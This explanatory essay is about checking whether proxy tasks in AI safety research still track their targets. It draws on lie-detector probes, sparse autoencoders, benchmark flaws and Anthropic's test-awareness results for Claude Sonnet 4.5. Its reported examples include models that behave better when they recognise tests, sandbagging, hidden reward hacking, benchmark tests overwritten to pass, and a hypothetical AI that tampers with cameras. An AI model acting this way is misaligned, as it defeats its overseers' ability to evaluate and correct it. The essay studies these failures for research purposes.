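# Red-teaming one's own research direction: checking whether a proxy task still tracks the real target

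## What a proxy task is and why researchers attack their own

A proxy task is a task that researchers can do and score now, chosen because success on it should be evidence of progress toward something they cannot yet test. Red-teaming a research direction means attacking its proxy task, much as a security team attacks its own company's network, to find out whether good results on it are still evidence of that progress.

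A group that wants to catch AI systems lying collects conversations in which a language model lies, builds a detector, and reports the share of lies it catches. Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 collected lies, the model first writes something like "I should lie now" in its reasoning. A detector that only looks for such admissions will catch 95 per cent of the lies, but it will catch none when an auditor runs it on a model that lies strategically, to protect a plan, and writes no admission. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team (researchers who study what goes on inside AI models), gives this example, though the numbers here are invented.

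### Target, proxy, metric

The *target* is what the researchers ultimately want to achieve or find out. In the example, it is detecting strategic deception, which is narrower than catching lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a monitor that catches a lie by comparing the statement with the correct answer is not detecting deception. The proxy task is to catch the lies in the collection. The *metric* is the number the group uses to measure success, here the share of lies caught. A proxy *tracks* its target when doing better on the proxy reliably goes with doing better on the target. *Divergence* is when the proxy score improves while the target stays the same or gets worse, as happened to the auditor.

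A group can't detect divergence between a proxy and its target by watching the proxy score, because a rising score looks the same whether or not the target is rising with it. The group needs a separate measurement of the target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, describes a mismatch between a proxy and an "independently measured target".

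The best-known cause of divergence is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people optimise it. The British economist Charles Goodhart expressed the idea in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. Ordinary research creates the same pressure when a group tries twenty versions of a detector, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. Part of each gain comes from better lie detection and part from quirks of the collection, and picking the top score rewards both equally.

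A proxy that correlates well with its target at first may stop tracking it under optimisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this in symbols. Suppose a proxy *M* and a target *V* correlate positively across the cases seen so far. The course of action with the highest expected *M* still need not have the highest expected *V*, because the correlation describes outcomes that people happened to observe, while optimisation pushes towards extreme outcomes, of which they may have observed very few.

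How much damage this does depends on the error, the discrepancy between *M* and *V*. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews theoretical results in which the outcome depends on whether the target or the error has the heavier tail, meaning it more often takes extreme values. If the target does, a very high score mostly reflects real success, and further optimisation continues to improve the target. As the error's tail grows relatively heavier, the correlation between score and target under strong optimisation falls toward zero, and the extra effort becomes useless (the "weak" case). In the "strong" case the correlation turns negative, and the expected value of the target falls as the score rises. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency, and some proxies remain useful under heavy optimisation, but a group usually doesn't know which case it is in.

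### Why not study the target directly?

Often the target does not exist yet. The Google DeepMind team wants to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, turn out well. Because it expects future models to differ in kind from today's, it concludes that researchers can rarely study their real goal directly. Neel Nanda gives an example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work. He would like to be able to make future models believe that they are not being tested, so that their behaviour in safety tests is informative. Nobody can try this on a future model, but some current models already recognise tests and behave better in them, so researchers can try to suppress that behaviour now.

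Other targets are rare events that researchers would rather not wait for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, concerns an AI research assistant that sabotages safety research inside an AI company. The evaluators simulate the setting by giving the model the role of an assistant at such a company and asking it to help with research. They vary the purpose of the research, whether the research threatens to replace the model, and whether the model works alone or with a user.

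Sometimes researchers need a proxy because testing the real target would be unethical. A study of how much AI helps people do serious harm cannot have volunteers do that harm, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends safe tasks that require similar abilities. It concedes that performance on these tasks does not always predict what happens in the world. This is a problem of external validity, the degree to which a finding holds outside the conditions of the study.

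Some outcomes also take a long time to observe. A journal editor would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* observes that this information is not available in time. Faculty committees then hire based on publication records that cannot include it.

When the best available proxy is very poor, the Google DeepMind team thinks researchers should usually wait until more advanced models make a better one possible, rather than use it.

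### The three questions

The practice in its current wording comes from that same essay. The team had turned away from its earlier ambition, the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks, toward work that it could check against tasks. It calls the target a "North Star", and it has a simple criterion for a good proxy task: if you succeeded on it, would you actually come to believe that you had made progress on the target? Then comes the warning about Goodhart's law, and with it the advice to red-team one's own work regularly. Researchers should keep asking how the proxy could diverge from what they care about, what they would miss by looking only at the metric, and what happens when they test on a different distribution, meaning a different range of cases. If the proxy no longer tracks the target, they should adjust it or pick another. (The essay also has advice on time limits for exploratory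 work.)

The team questions its own work on models that recognise tests, at least in a footnote. It asks whether the models are really aware of being evaluated or only aware that a scenario is fictional. A method that suppressed awareness of fiction might do nothing about awareness of evaluation.

The questions are easy to answer for the imaginary lie detector, because its flaw is part of the story, but harder for real detectors. Readers will need some vocabulary to follow what researchers found when they attacked real ones.

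A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing its answer) to detect a property, such as harmful intent in a request. It learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property the researchers intended.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents a model's activations using a few active features out of many, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and later judged that it would have progressed faster with proxy tasks than with the technical metrics it was improving.

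A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, so that they can test methods for finding or fixing it. Because they know about the flaw independently of the method under test, they have a ground truth to check the method's results against. However, a flaw that was trained in deliberately may not resemble one that arises by itself.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests whether four lie detectors still work on a different distribution of lies. Most earlier evidence came from models that had been told to lie. On those lies, the three detectors that use activations or word probabilities reached median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers then trained 13 model organisms to hide something, such as a belief about the user's sex or a habit of doing badly at mathematics on purpose. On these, the same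 three detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth, a language model that reads the organism's written reasoning, scored 0.82. But the researchers had confirmed the organisms' hidden beliefs by reading that same reasoning, which they say partly explains the good score. This makes the fourth detector worryingly similar to the one that looks for "I should lie now".

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that some probes built to detect lying tracked obedience instead. A model that has learned to be honest disobeys when it lies, so lying and disobedience occur together in ordinary training data. To separate them, the researchers asked for sums with the answer in square brackets, then supplied a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". A probe for truth should rate the correct answer as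 more truthful, but nearly every earlier probe rated the wrong one higher. One of these probes, trained on a dataset of almost 130,000 responses, scored 0.906 at telling true answers from falsehoods that a model produced while playing a role, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That score alone would have made it look like a good lie detector, but it scored 0.032 on the bracket test.

Similar problems have arisen with SAEs. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that features automatically labeled "deception" rarely activated while models lied strategically.

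### An objection: how would anyone know?

In April 2026 a reviewer on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, endorsed the team's change of course but objected that the essay covers Goodhart's law in a single paragraph. The paragraph contains advice to replace a proxy that has stopped tracking its target, but no way to detect when this has happened. The reviewer called detecting this the central open problem in the framework and asked for a method that would do so before a group has spent months optimising the wrong thing.

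The objection is fair. The questions are useful for raising suspicions, but only the one about distribution comes with an experiment, and none comes with a threshold for stopping. In the team's defence, no answer can be complete when the target lies in the future, since anyone who could measure the target would not need the proxy. A group can still test against cases somewhat closer to the target than its own benchmark, as Cooney and colleagues did with trained lies. That evidence is partial, and their model organisms are themselves only stand-ins for a dangerous model.

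Another response is to rely less on proxies. According to the Google DeepMind team, Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability group at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them during the research. This view has some merit, because researchers can't overfit to a task they haven't been working on. The team replies that Lindsey's group has unusual access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue, and that most researchers should not count on having either.

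### Red-teaming a direction and red-teaming a model

"Red-teaming" already had a settled meaning in AI, which is easy to confuse with red-teaming a research direction. People who red-team a model try to make it produce a bad output, for instance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its refusals. Ulurmak and Kurban note that jailbreak success varies with the number of attempts allowed and with who or what judges it. Researchers also red-team methods. In the version that Cooney and colleagues describe, a red team builds a testbed that contains lies, and a blue team tries to identify them without too many false alarms.

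Someone who red-teams a research direction attacks the inference from "we score well on this task" to "we are closer to the target". The attack can succeed even if no model misbehaves and the method works perfectly well on its task. In one experiment that the Google DeepMind team admires, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues, who did not know the goal, to find it. The colleagues had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the winning solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The team doubts that this would work on a real case, but still thinks the experiment taught the field something about finding hidden goals. The attack weakened the evidence without making it worthless, which is probably the usual result.

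### An older version of the problem

Psychologists were arguing about this seventy years earlier, because anxiety and intelligence can't be observed directly and every test of them is a stand-in. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the classic account of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl argued that investigators must examine construct validity whenever no available yardstick is fully adequate. One of their examples describes the problem now called Goodhart's law. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves their schoolwork, the test is measuring something real, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. They thought validation never finishes. A researcher can keep an interpretation of a test while its predictions hold, but can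 never show it to be correct, and essentially negative evidence about a published test should serve as a "stop sign" until someone reconciles the test with the theory or abandons it. They also objected to testers who offered a plausible story in place of evidence, writing that "Rationalization is not construct validation." The tester has to state the theory connecting the test to what it measures, clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and then derive predictions that could fail.

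## Writing down why the proxy should track the target

Before the work starts, a research group can do for its proxy task what Cronbach and Meehl asked of testers. In about a page, the group names the target, the proxy task and the metric, then lists the assumptions that must be true for a better score to mean progress on the target. Without the list, critics have no specific claims to challenge, and the group can quietly change its reasons when a result disappoints.

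Few organisations do this unprompted. Dewar, Builder and colleagues observed in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), a report for the US Army, that planners rarely write down the assumptions behind their plans. Even those who do leave some out, and these become apparent only on reflection and study.

### Would success be evidence?

Probability theory gives a more exact form of the Google DeepMind team's test, whether success on the proxy would convince you of progress on the target. Success is evidence of progress only to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

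P(success | progress) / P(success | no progress)

A group that has learned nothing about deception can use a simple word search to score 95 per cent on the imaginary collection of lies, about as easily as a group that has learned a lot. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the score shouldn't change anyone's view of how much a group has learned about deception.

The team's own work on SAEs did badly on this test. For months the team tried to reduce approximation error, roughly the information that an SAE loses. An error of zero would have been wonderful, but the team could not say what a smaller, nonzero error meant or how small it had to be. It now sees no clear target behind that number. The team learned more by testing a falsifiable prediction, that a classifier built on a few SAE features would hold up better than other classifiers on unfamiliar data. It mostly didn't, and results like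 this led the team to give SAEs a lower priority.

It is easy to answer the test with a bare "yes", and a group that has spent a year on its proxy will probably do so. The explanation is the useful part because it contains the assumptions.

### From a score to a decision

Exam designers have a standard way to find these assumptions. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, divides the reasoning from an observation to a decision into four inferences. For the lie detector, these would be as follows.

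- Scoring: the labels are right, so the detector gets credit only for catching real lies.
- Generalisation: the score on these 1,000 lies reflects how the detector would do on others of the same sort.
- Extrapolation: the score reflects how the detector would do on a deployed model that lies strategically.
- Implications: the score is good enough to justify a decision, such as installing the detector or funding another year of work.

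The word search could pass on scoring and generalisation, but it fails on extrapolation. The guide advises researchers to collect evidence for all four inferences and focus on the most questionable assumptions.

The page should also say what the group will use the score for. Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026), writing about health questionnaires in *The argument-based approach to validity*, object to the phrase "a valid measure" because they think validity belongs to an interpretation of a score in a particular context of use. For example, a benchmark might be good enough for choosing between two lie detectors but useless for deciding whether to trust either.

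### Replacing the model, the treatment or the outcome

In machine learning many proxies stand in for an experiment that nobody can afford. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, work out what researchers assume when they use one. They start from the ideal experiment. A training recipe, ψ, covers everything about a model's training that its developers control, such as the architecture and the data. A treatment, a, is a change to the recipe, for instance adding mathematics texts. An outcome, y, is a result that the developers care about, such as a benchmark score. The effect of the treatment is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it (∅ stands for no change):

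τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

To measure this for one of the largest models, developers would have to train both versions many times. Instead, they replace part of the experiment with something cheaper (marked ′ below), and with each replacement they assume that the effect stays the same.

| What researchers replace | Example | What they assume | Validity most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
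| The model | 1 billion parameters in place of 90 billion | τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′) | External |
| The treatment | Fine-tuning on mathematics in place of pre-training on it | τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ) | Construct |
| The outcome | A measure of prediction error in place of performance on a task | τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ) | Construct |

König and colleagues take four kinds of validity from the social sciences. Statistical validity concerns whether an estimate from a limited number of runs is reliable, and internal validity whether it reflects a real causal effect. Cheap experiments are usually fine on both counts, because a group can train plenty of small models and control what differs between them. External validity is in danger when the model is smaller than the one that matters. With a substitute treatment or outcome the group can use the right model, but it may be answering a different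 question, which is a failure of construct validity. (Comparisons among models that already exist have another weakness. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once, so internal validity is the main worry.)

Privacy research offers an example of a method that changes the question. Researchers want to know how much a model reveals of private documents in its pre-training data, the huge body of text it first learns from. They can't repeat the pre-training, so they fine-tune the finished model on private documents, typically in several passes. Pre-training usually involves a single pass, and models tend to forget what they saw early in it, whereas repeated passes make them leak more. The proxy therefore overestimates the leakage, and developers who trust it may give up performance for protection they don't need. The method assumes that a document leaks as much after several passes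 of fine-tuning as after one pass of pre-training. Anyone who works on memorisation would object to that assumption if it were written down, but it is easy to miss while it stays implicit in the choice of method.

Small models have a better record. In one case that König and colleagues cite, developers accurately predicted how a 67-billion-parameter model would perform from models that had used a thousandth of the computing power. Other predictions fail, for instance when the mix of training data changes, and a small model can't show a behaviour that only appears above a certain size. Experiments on small models, however many, can't establish that a result holds at scale, because researchers still have to assume that the trend continues past their largest model, and only a larger model can test that.

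A proxy can fail where people most need it. To save money, some researchers estimate a benchmark score from a small subset of the questions. These estimates are inaccurate for the best-performing models, so a developer who relies on them could overlook the best one.

The framework compares a proxy experiment with the ideal one, but König and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the ideal experiment measures the right thing. This limit matters a great deal for AI safety. All three equations could hold for a benchmark of "general reasoning ability" that measures something else. A group's list of assumptions therefore needs at least one more, connecting the original outcome to the target.

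### Ranking the assumptions

A thorough list of assumptions will be too long to test in full. Dewar and colleagues call an assumption important if the organisation would significantly change its plans on finding it false. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" and separately asks how vulnerable each one is. The assumptions to worry about are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Almost any plan depends on the sun rising tomorrow, but nobody needs to monitor that assumption because it isn't vulnerable.

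A research group can adapt this by asking two questions about each assumption. If it were false, would we still want the score? What evidence do we have for it, besides everyone in the field assuming it? Rough answers are enough to decide which assumptions to test first. The group starts with any assumption that the whole project depends on and that it can cite no evidence for.

Dewar also recommends showing the list to an outsider with the words "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of," because people who read that tend to look for a missing one. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company's plans appeared to assume an endless economic boom. The planner was taken aback but agreed that it would be prudent to consider a downturn. The market turned before the company had made much progress on this.

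Stories like this are most of the evidence for the method. Dewar concedes that surprises that never happened are difficult to count, and the 1993 report's own test of a planning method is whether planners find it useful. Still, the exercise takes a research group only an afternoon.

The last item on the page is a stop condition, a result that would make the group change or drop the proxy. Dewar and colleagues' equivalent is a "signpost", an event or threshold that shows an assumption has broken or become dangerously weak, and they insist that it be unambiguous. "We will reconsider if the test starts to look unrealistic" is too ambiguous, because the people who built the test would also judge whether it looks unrealistic.

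### A worked record: the alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a pre-release safety test that used 100 staged prompts to tempt the model to do something unethical. In one scenario, the model works for a company that has been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and the model has a chance to delete the incriminating files without leaving a trace. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions on about 11 per cent of the prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none.

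The record below is a reconstruction of what a group could have written before seeing that result. The thresholds in the stop condition are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | How often the model would take harmful actions in real use |
| Proxy task | 100 staged prompts that give the model an opportunity to act unethically |
| Metric | The share of prompts on which it takes a misaligned action |
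| Assumptions | The scoring catches misaligned actions. A hundred prompts are enough. The staged situations resemble real ones in which a model might misbehave. The model acts in a test as it would if the situation were real. |
| Weakest assumption | The model acts in a test as it would if the situation were real. |
| Stop condition | Stop treating the score as a forecast of real behaviour if the model remarks on more than 20 of the 100 prompts that this looks like a test, or if suppressing its recognition of tests brings out misaligned actions on 5 or more. |

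The result depends on the scoring, which researchers can check by reading 100 responses. The number of prompts affects only the precision of the result. A model that misbehaves on 3 per cent of such prompts has about a one in twenty chance of showing no misbehaviour on 100 of them, so a score of zero cannot rule out a low rate.

The resemblance to real situations is less certain. The Google DeepMind team calls today's alignment tests "highly contrived", and Anthropic accepts that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about how it behaves in the real world.

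The assumption that the model acts as it would in real use has the weakest support. If it is false, a perfect score may reflect skill at spotting tests. The main evidence for it was that earlier models seldom mentioned tests, but this was never strong evidence because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In scenarios that the UK's AI Security Institute ran, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned tests 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

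On Anthropic's 100 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time, which alone would have met the stop condition. The company's researchers then partly suppressed the model's internal recognition of tests and ran the prompts again. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a maximum of 8 to 9 per cent.

The Google DeepMind team goes too far in concluding that the tests were measuring recognition of tests and not alignment. The results better fit Anthropic's own reading, that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. The 8 to 9 per cent comes from the most effective of several versions of the intervention, and most of the others produced between 0 and 5 per cent. The results also varied between tests. On 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, it mentioned a test every time, yet suppression raised misaligned actions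 from zero to only a few per cent, compared with more than 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. The 8 per cent figure also isn't the model's "true" rate of misalignment, because the suppression was incomplete and the prompts were as artificial as before.

The suppression experiment also rests on the assumption that the intervention removes only recognition. If it also weakened the model's ethics, it would have created the misbehaviour that it seemed to reveal. Anthropic found that random interventions of similar strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model isn't enough to cause the effect. The company thinks weakened ethics is an unlikely explanation but can't definitively rule it out, and it suggests that in some cases the intervention may have made the model reason less well.

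How far the score can be trusted depends on what it is used for, as Hawkins and colleagues would expect. It poorly predicts how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in deployment, but there is more support for the claim that the model behaves better than Claude Sonnet 4. Suppression never raised the finished model's score above its predecessor's 11 per cent, and Anthropic saw no significant conflict between the tests and the model's behaviour in pilot use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model improved even in situations it could not have told apart from ordinary use. However, Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model for deception, could not rule out that recognition explained part of its low score. Claude Sonnet 4 may also have recognised some tests and behaved better in them, in which case its 11 per cent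 is too low and the real improvement could be larger than it looks.

Anthropic soon acted much as a stop condition would require, declining to report full results from a related set of tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage, which comes from the October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often said that it was being tested. Because the set consisted of many variations on three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the rest as tests without saying so. Researchers would still have to decide whether to repair or drop such a test.

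The assumption has weakened since then. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. A group using such tests would have to check for these effects in each new model, because one model behaving the same in tests and in use is weak evidence that its successor will.

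## First question: how could the proxy come apart from the target?

A group that has listed its assumptions knows where its proxy might fail, but it may not know how. To find out, it can check the proxy against known kinds of failure, then try to get a good score without the thing the score is supposed to measure. It can also work out in detail how its method could succeed on the proxy but fail on the target.

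### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the link between a metric and a goal. Several often act at once, but each has its own telltale sign.

In the *regressional* kind, the metric equals the goal plus some noise, so the top scorer is usually worse than it looks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The same problem arises when a group tests twenty lie detectors and keeps the highest-scoring one. A sign of it is that the winner's score drops when the group retests it on new cases of the same sort. Every inexact metric has this problem, but it is often mild, since the winner is still likely to be better than average.

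*Extremal* failures happen when optimisation reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes researchers fitted too simple a relationship, such as a straight line through data that curve away further out. Sometimes the relationship itself changes, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's range and the gauge reads too low. Estimating a benchmark score from a few questions, which is unreliable for the best models, looks like an extremal failure. The sign is that the top scorers look unlike any case on which somebody has checked the proxy. The relationship can change sharply, which makes extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones.

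In the *causal* kind, researchers change something that correlates with the target but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) concerns reward models, which predict how good people would find an answer and which developers use to train other models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting the answers it scores highest then produces longer answers that are no better. A group can check for this by padding some answers with filler and seeing whether their scores rise. Another sign is that two measures stop agreeing. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Results on two tests probably become less correlated, because skills that used to raise some pupils' marks on both no longer distinguish those pupils from the rest.

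*Adversarial* failures happen when someone with different goals responds to the metric. In a possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. In AI research, the model itself can be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover adversarial failures, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, but it warned that later models might. The philosopher Sven Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that language models now exploit loopholes in coding problems and hide that they do so. The sign of an adversarial failure is a score that changes with what the model knows about the scoring.

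Because of these mechanisms, checking a proxy on ordinary cases is not enough if people will select hard on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will face in use. For the lie detectors, that means checking the winner out of twenty, because the score might be a poor guide to the winner even if it is a fair guide to a typical detector.

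### Trying to cheat

The quickest way to attack a proxy is to look for the easiest method that scores well without the target property, and then run it. The imaginary group from earlier measured the share of lies that its detector caught. A detector that calls every statement a lie would catch 100 per cent of them, five points more than the word search.

Real benchmarks have had flaws that are almost as simple. One called τ-bench tests how well AI agents handle customers' requests, some of which are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these if it leaves the records unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, pointed out that an agent that does nothing at all would therefore pass 38 per cent of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, then a well-known model, managed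 35 per cent. (On the retail tasks, where fewer requests are impossible, doing nothing earns only 6 per cent.)

SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite files in the archive without knowing the password. It could swap in a test that always passes and score 100 per cent without solving any tasks.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two faults in benchmarks. An agent can complete some tasks without the ability they are supposed to require, as on τ-bench, or the scoring can record success when the agent has not completed the task, as on SWE-Lancer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with the tasks and seven had problems with the scoring.

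A proxy can also hide progress. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer. Changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 web-browser tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score on that part by 28 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues suggest supplying an automatic solver that completes each task correctly. If the solver fails, something is wrong with the task.

The right cheat depends on the proxy. For a classifier, it is often a rule that looks only at words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that detect what capabilities a request calls for. One model's probe classified 94 per cent of requests correctly, but a classifier that used only the words in the request, without their order, got 83 per cent. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the word-based classifier fell to 39 per cent and the probe to 60. The probe's lead grew from 11 points to 21, which suggests that it detects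 more than the words. But its accuracy also fell by 34 points, so it was probably relying on the wording to some extent.

When a method is supposed to learn something, the natural cheat to try is to stop it from learning. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder assigns each feature a direction in activation space. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with either the decoder or the encoder fixed at random values. In a third version, called "soft-frozen", the decoder's directions could move but had to stay near their random starting points.

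If the usual metrics show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, ordinary SAEs should easily beat these crippled baselines. Korznikov and colleagues report nearly equal scores. When they measured how well a language model's descriptions of features predict when the features activate, the baseline scored 0.87 and the ordinary SAE 0.90. On a test of editing facts inside the model, the baseline scored 0.73 and the ordinary SAE 0.72.

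These headline numbers make the baselines seem more random than they are. The closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which can still learn a fair amount. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated), so a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature unrelated to its starting point. The versions with a fully frozen part did clearly worse on some metrics. They explained about 60 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary SAE, and scored roughly 0.6 on editing facts.

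One metric measures how well a single feature can pick out a concept, such as whether a text is positive or negative. At one setting, even an SAE with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because an SAE has tens of thousands of features, so some will match almost any concept by chance. A group therefore can't use a good score on this metric to argue that its SAE has learned meaningful directions.

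Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs against a known ground truth, using artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variation, which would normally look like a decent result. But three had found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth had found 43 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

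### Telling a failure story

Simple baselines reveal only failures that somebody can produce today. To look for others, a group can write a specific story in which its method succeeds on the proxy and fails on the target. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes working like this in *My research methodology* (2021). He thinks of a way to train a safe AI, looks for a plausible story in which that training produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction, and then tries to improve or replace the method.

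In one proposal, an AI predicts what its cameras would record if it followed various plans. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI learns to choose plans that they would rate highly. In Christiano's failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that quietly gains it enough influence to tamper with the cameras and show people pleasing but false footage. They rate this footage above any real outcome, so the plan gets excellent ratings whatever is happening in the world.

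Christiano next adds detail to see whether the story still makes sense. How would the AI tamper with the cameras? Perhaps it changes some configuration files, creating a security hole that nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Some stories do not survive this. In one, an AI predicted events by simulating the world at the level of atoms, which turned out to be impossible because the simulation would have had to include the AI's own computer. (A less extreme version of the story did survive.)

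For the imaginary lie detector, the story might be that a company penalises its next model for writing admissions like "I should lie now". The model keeps lying but stops writing the admissions, so a detector that relies on them stops working. The group can test this story in an afternoon by deleting the admissions from the 950 conversations that contain them. If the story is right, the detector should stop catching those lies. If it still catches most of them, the story is wrong about this detector.

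A good way to start is to ask whether a system without the target property could pass the proxy task. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, turns this question into a test of "discriminative validity". Researchers state the capability they claim to measure, work out what mechanism a system would need to have it, and check whether the benchmark can distinguish that mechanism from something simpler. The benchmark fails if a system without the required mechanism can pass, or if the benchmark can't single out a system that has it.

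Kalaitzidis applies the test to a proposal for AI that learns autonomously. On one theory of learning, such a system must continually correct itself using feedback from its surroundings. The number of attempts a system needs to master a task can't show whether it corrects itself this way, because a system with fixed parameters might also master the task quickly.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that certain deception probes detect whether a model is working under instructions to deceive rather than whether it has deceived anyone. They would flag the model even if its answer happened to be correct. A group could still use them to monitor for deceptive intent, but it would have to stop describing them as detectors of successful deception.

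Taken literally, Kalaitzidis's test is too strict for most safety research. A large enough table of memorised answers could pass almost any benchmark that measures only behaviour. Researchers would also welcome a lie detector that reliably caught strategic lies, even if it worked through a mechanism nobody expected. It is more useful to ask how easily a system without the target property could pass than to ask about a mechanism. To Kalaitzidis's credit, *The Evaluation Trap* says people should reject its own framework if standard benchmarks predict a system's behaviour in new conditions at least as well as the benchmarks it recommends.

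### Must a proxy fail eventually?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result close to the claim that optimising any proxy eventually harms the target. If that claim were guaranteed, a group would need only a good idea of when to stop, not stories of how the proxy could fail. In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and people want more of each. The proxy includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and resources are limited, so past a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

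Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue (*A*), engagement quality (*B*), content diversity (*C*) and community well-being (*D*), so the true value is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Because attention and space are limited, *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² can be at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise *A* + *B*. The starting values below are invented, and no attribute can go below zero.

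| Stage | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* | Proxy (*A* + *B*) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best point on the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together. Beyond the middle row, the loss in diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain in revenue and engagement.

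The last row follows from a short argument. Suppose the system has finished optimising and diversity is still above zero. The system could then raise the proxy by reducing diversity slightly and using the freed attention to increase revenue, so it had not finished optimising. Everything the proxy omits therefore ends up at its minimum.

This is not necessarily a catastrophe, since the minimum might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem therefore assumes compactness, which means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, whichever attributes the proxy includes, the true value eventually falls below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

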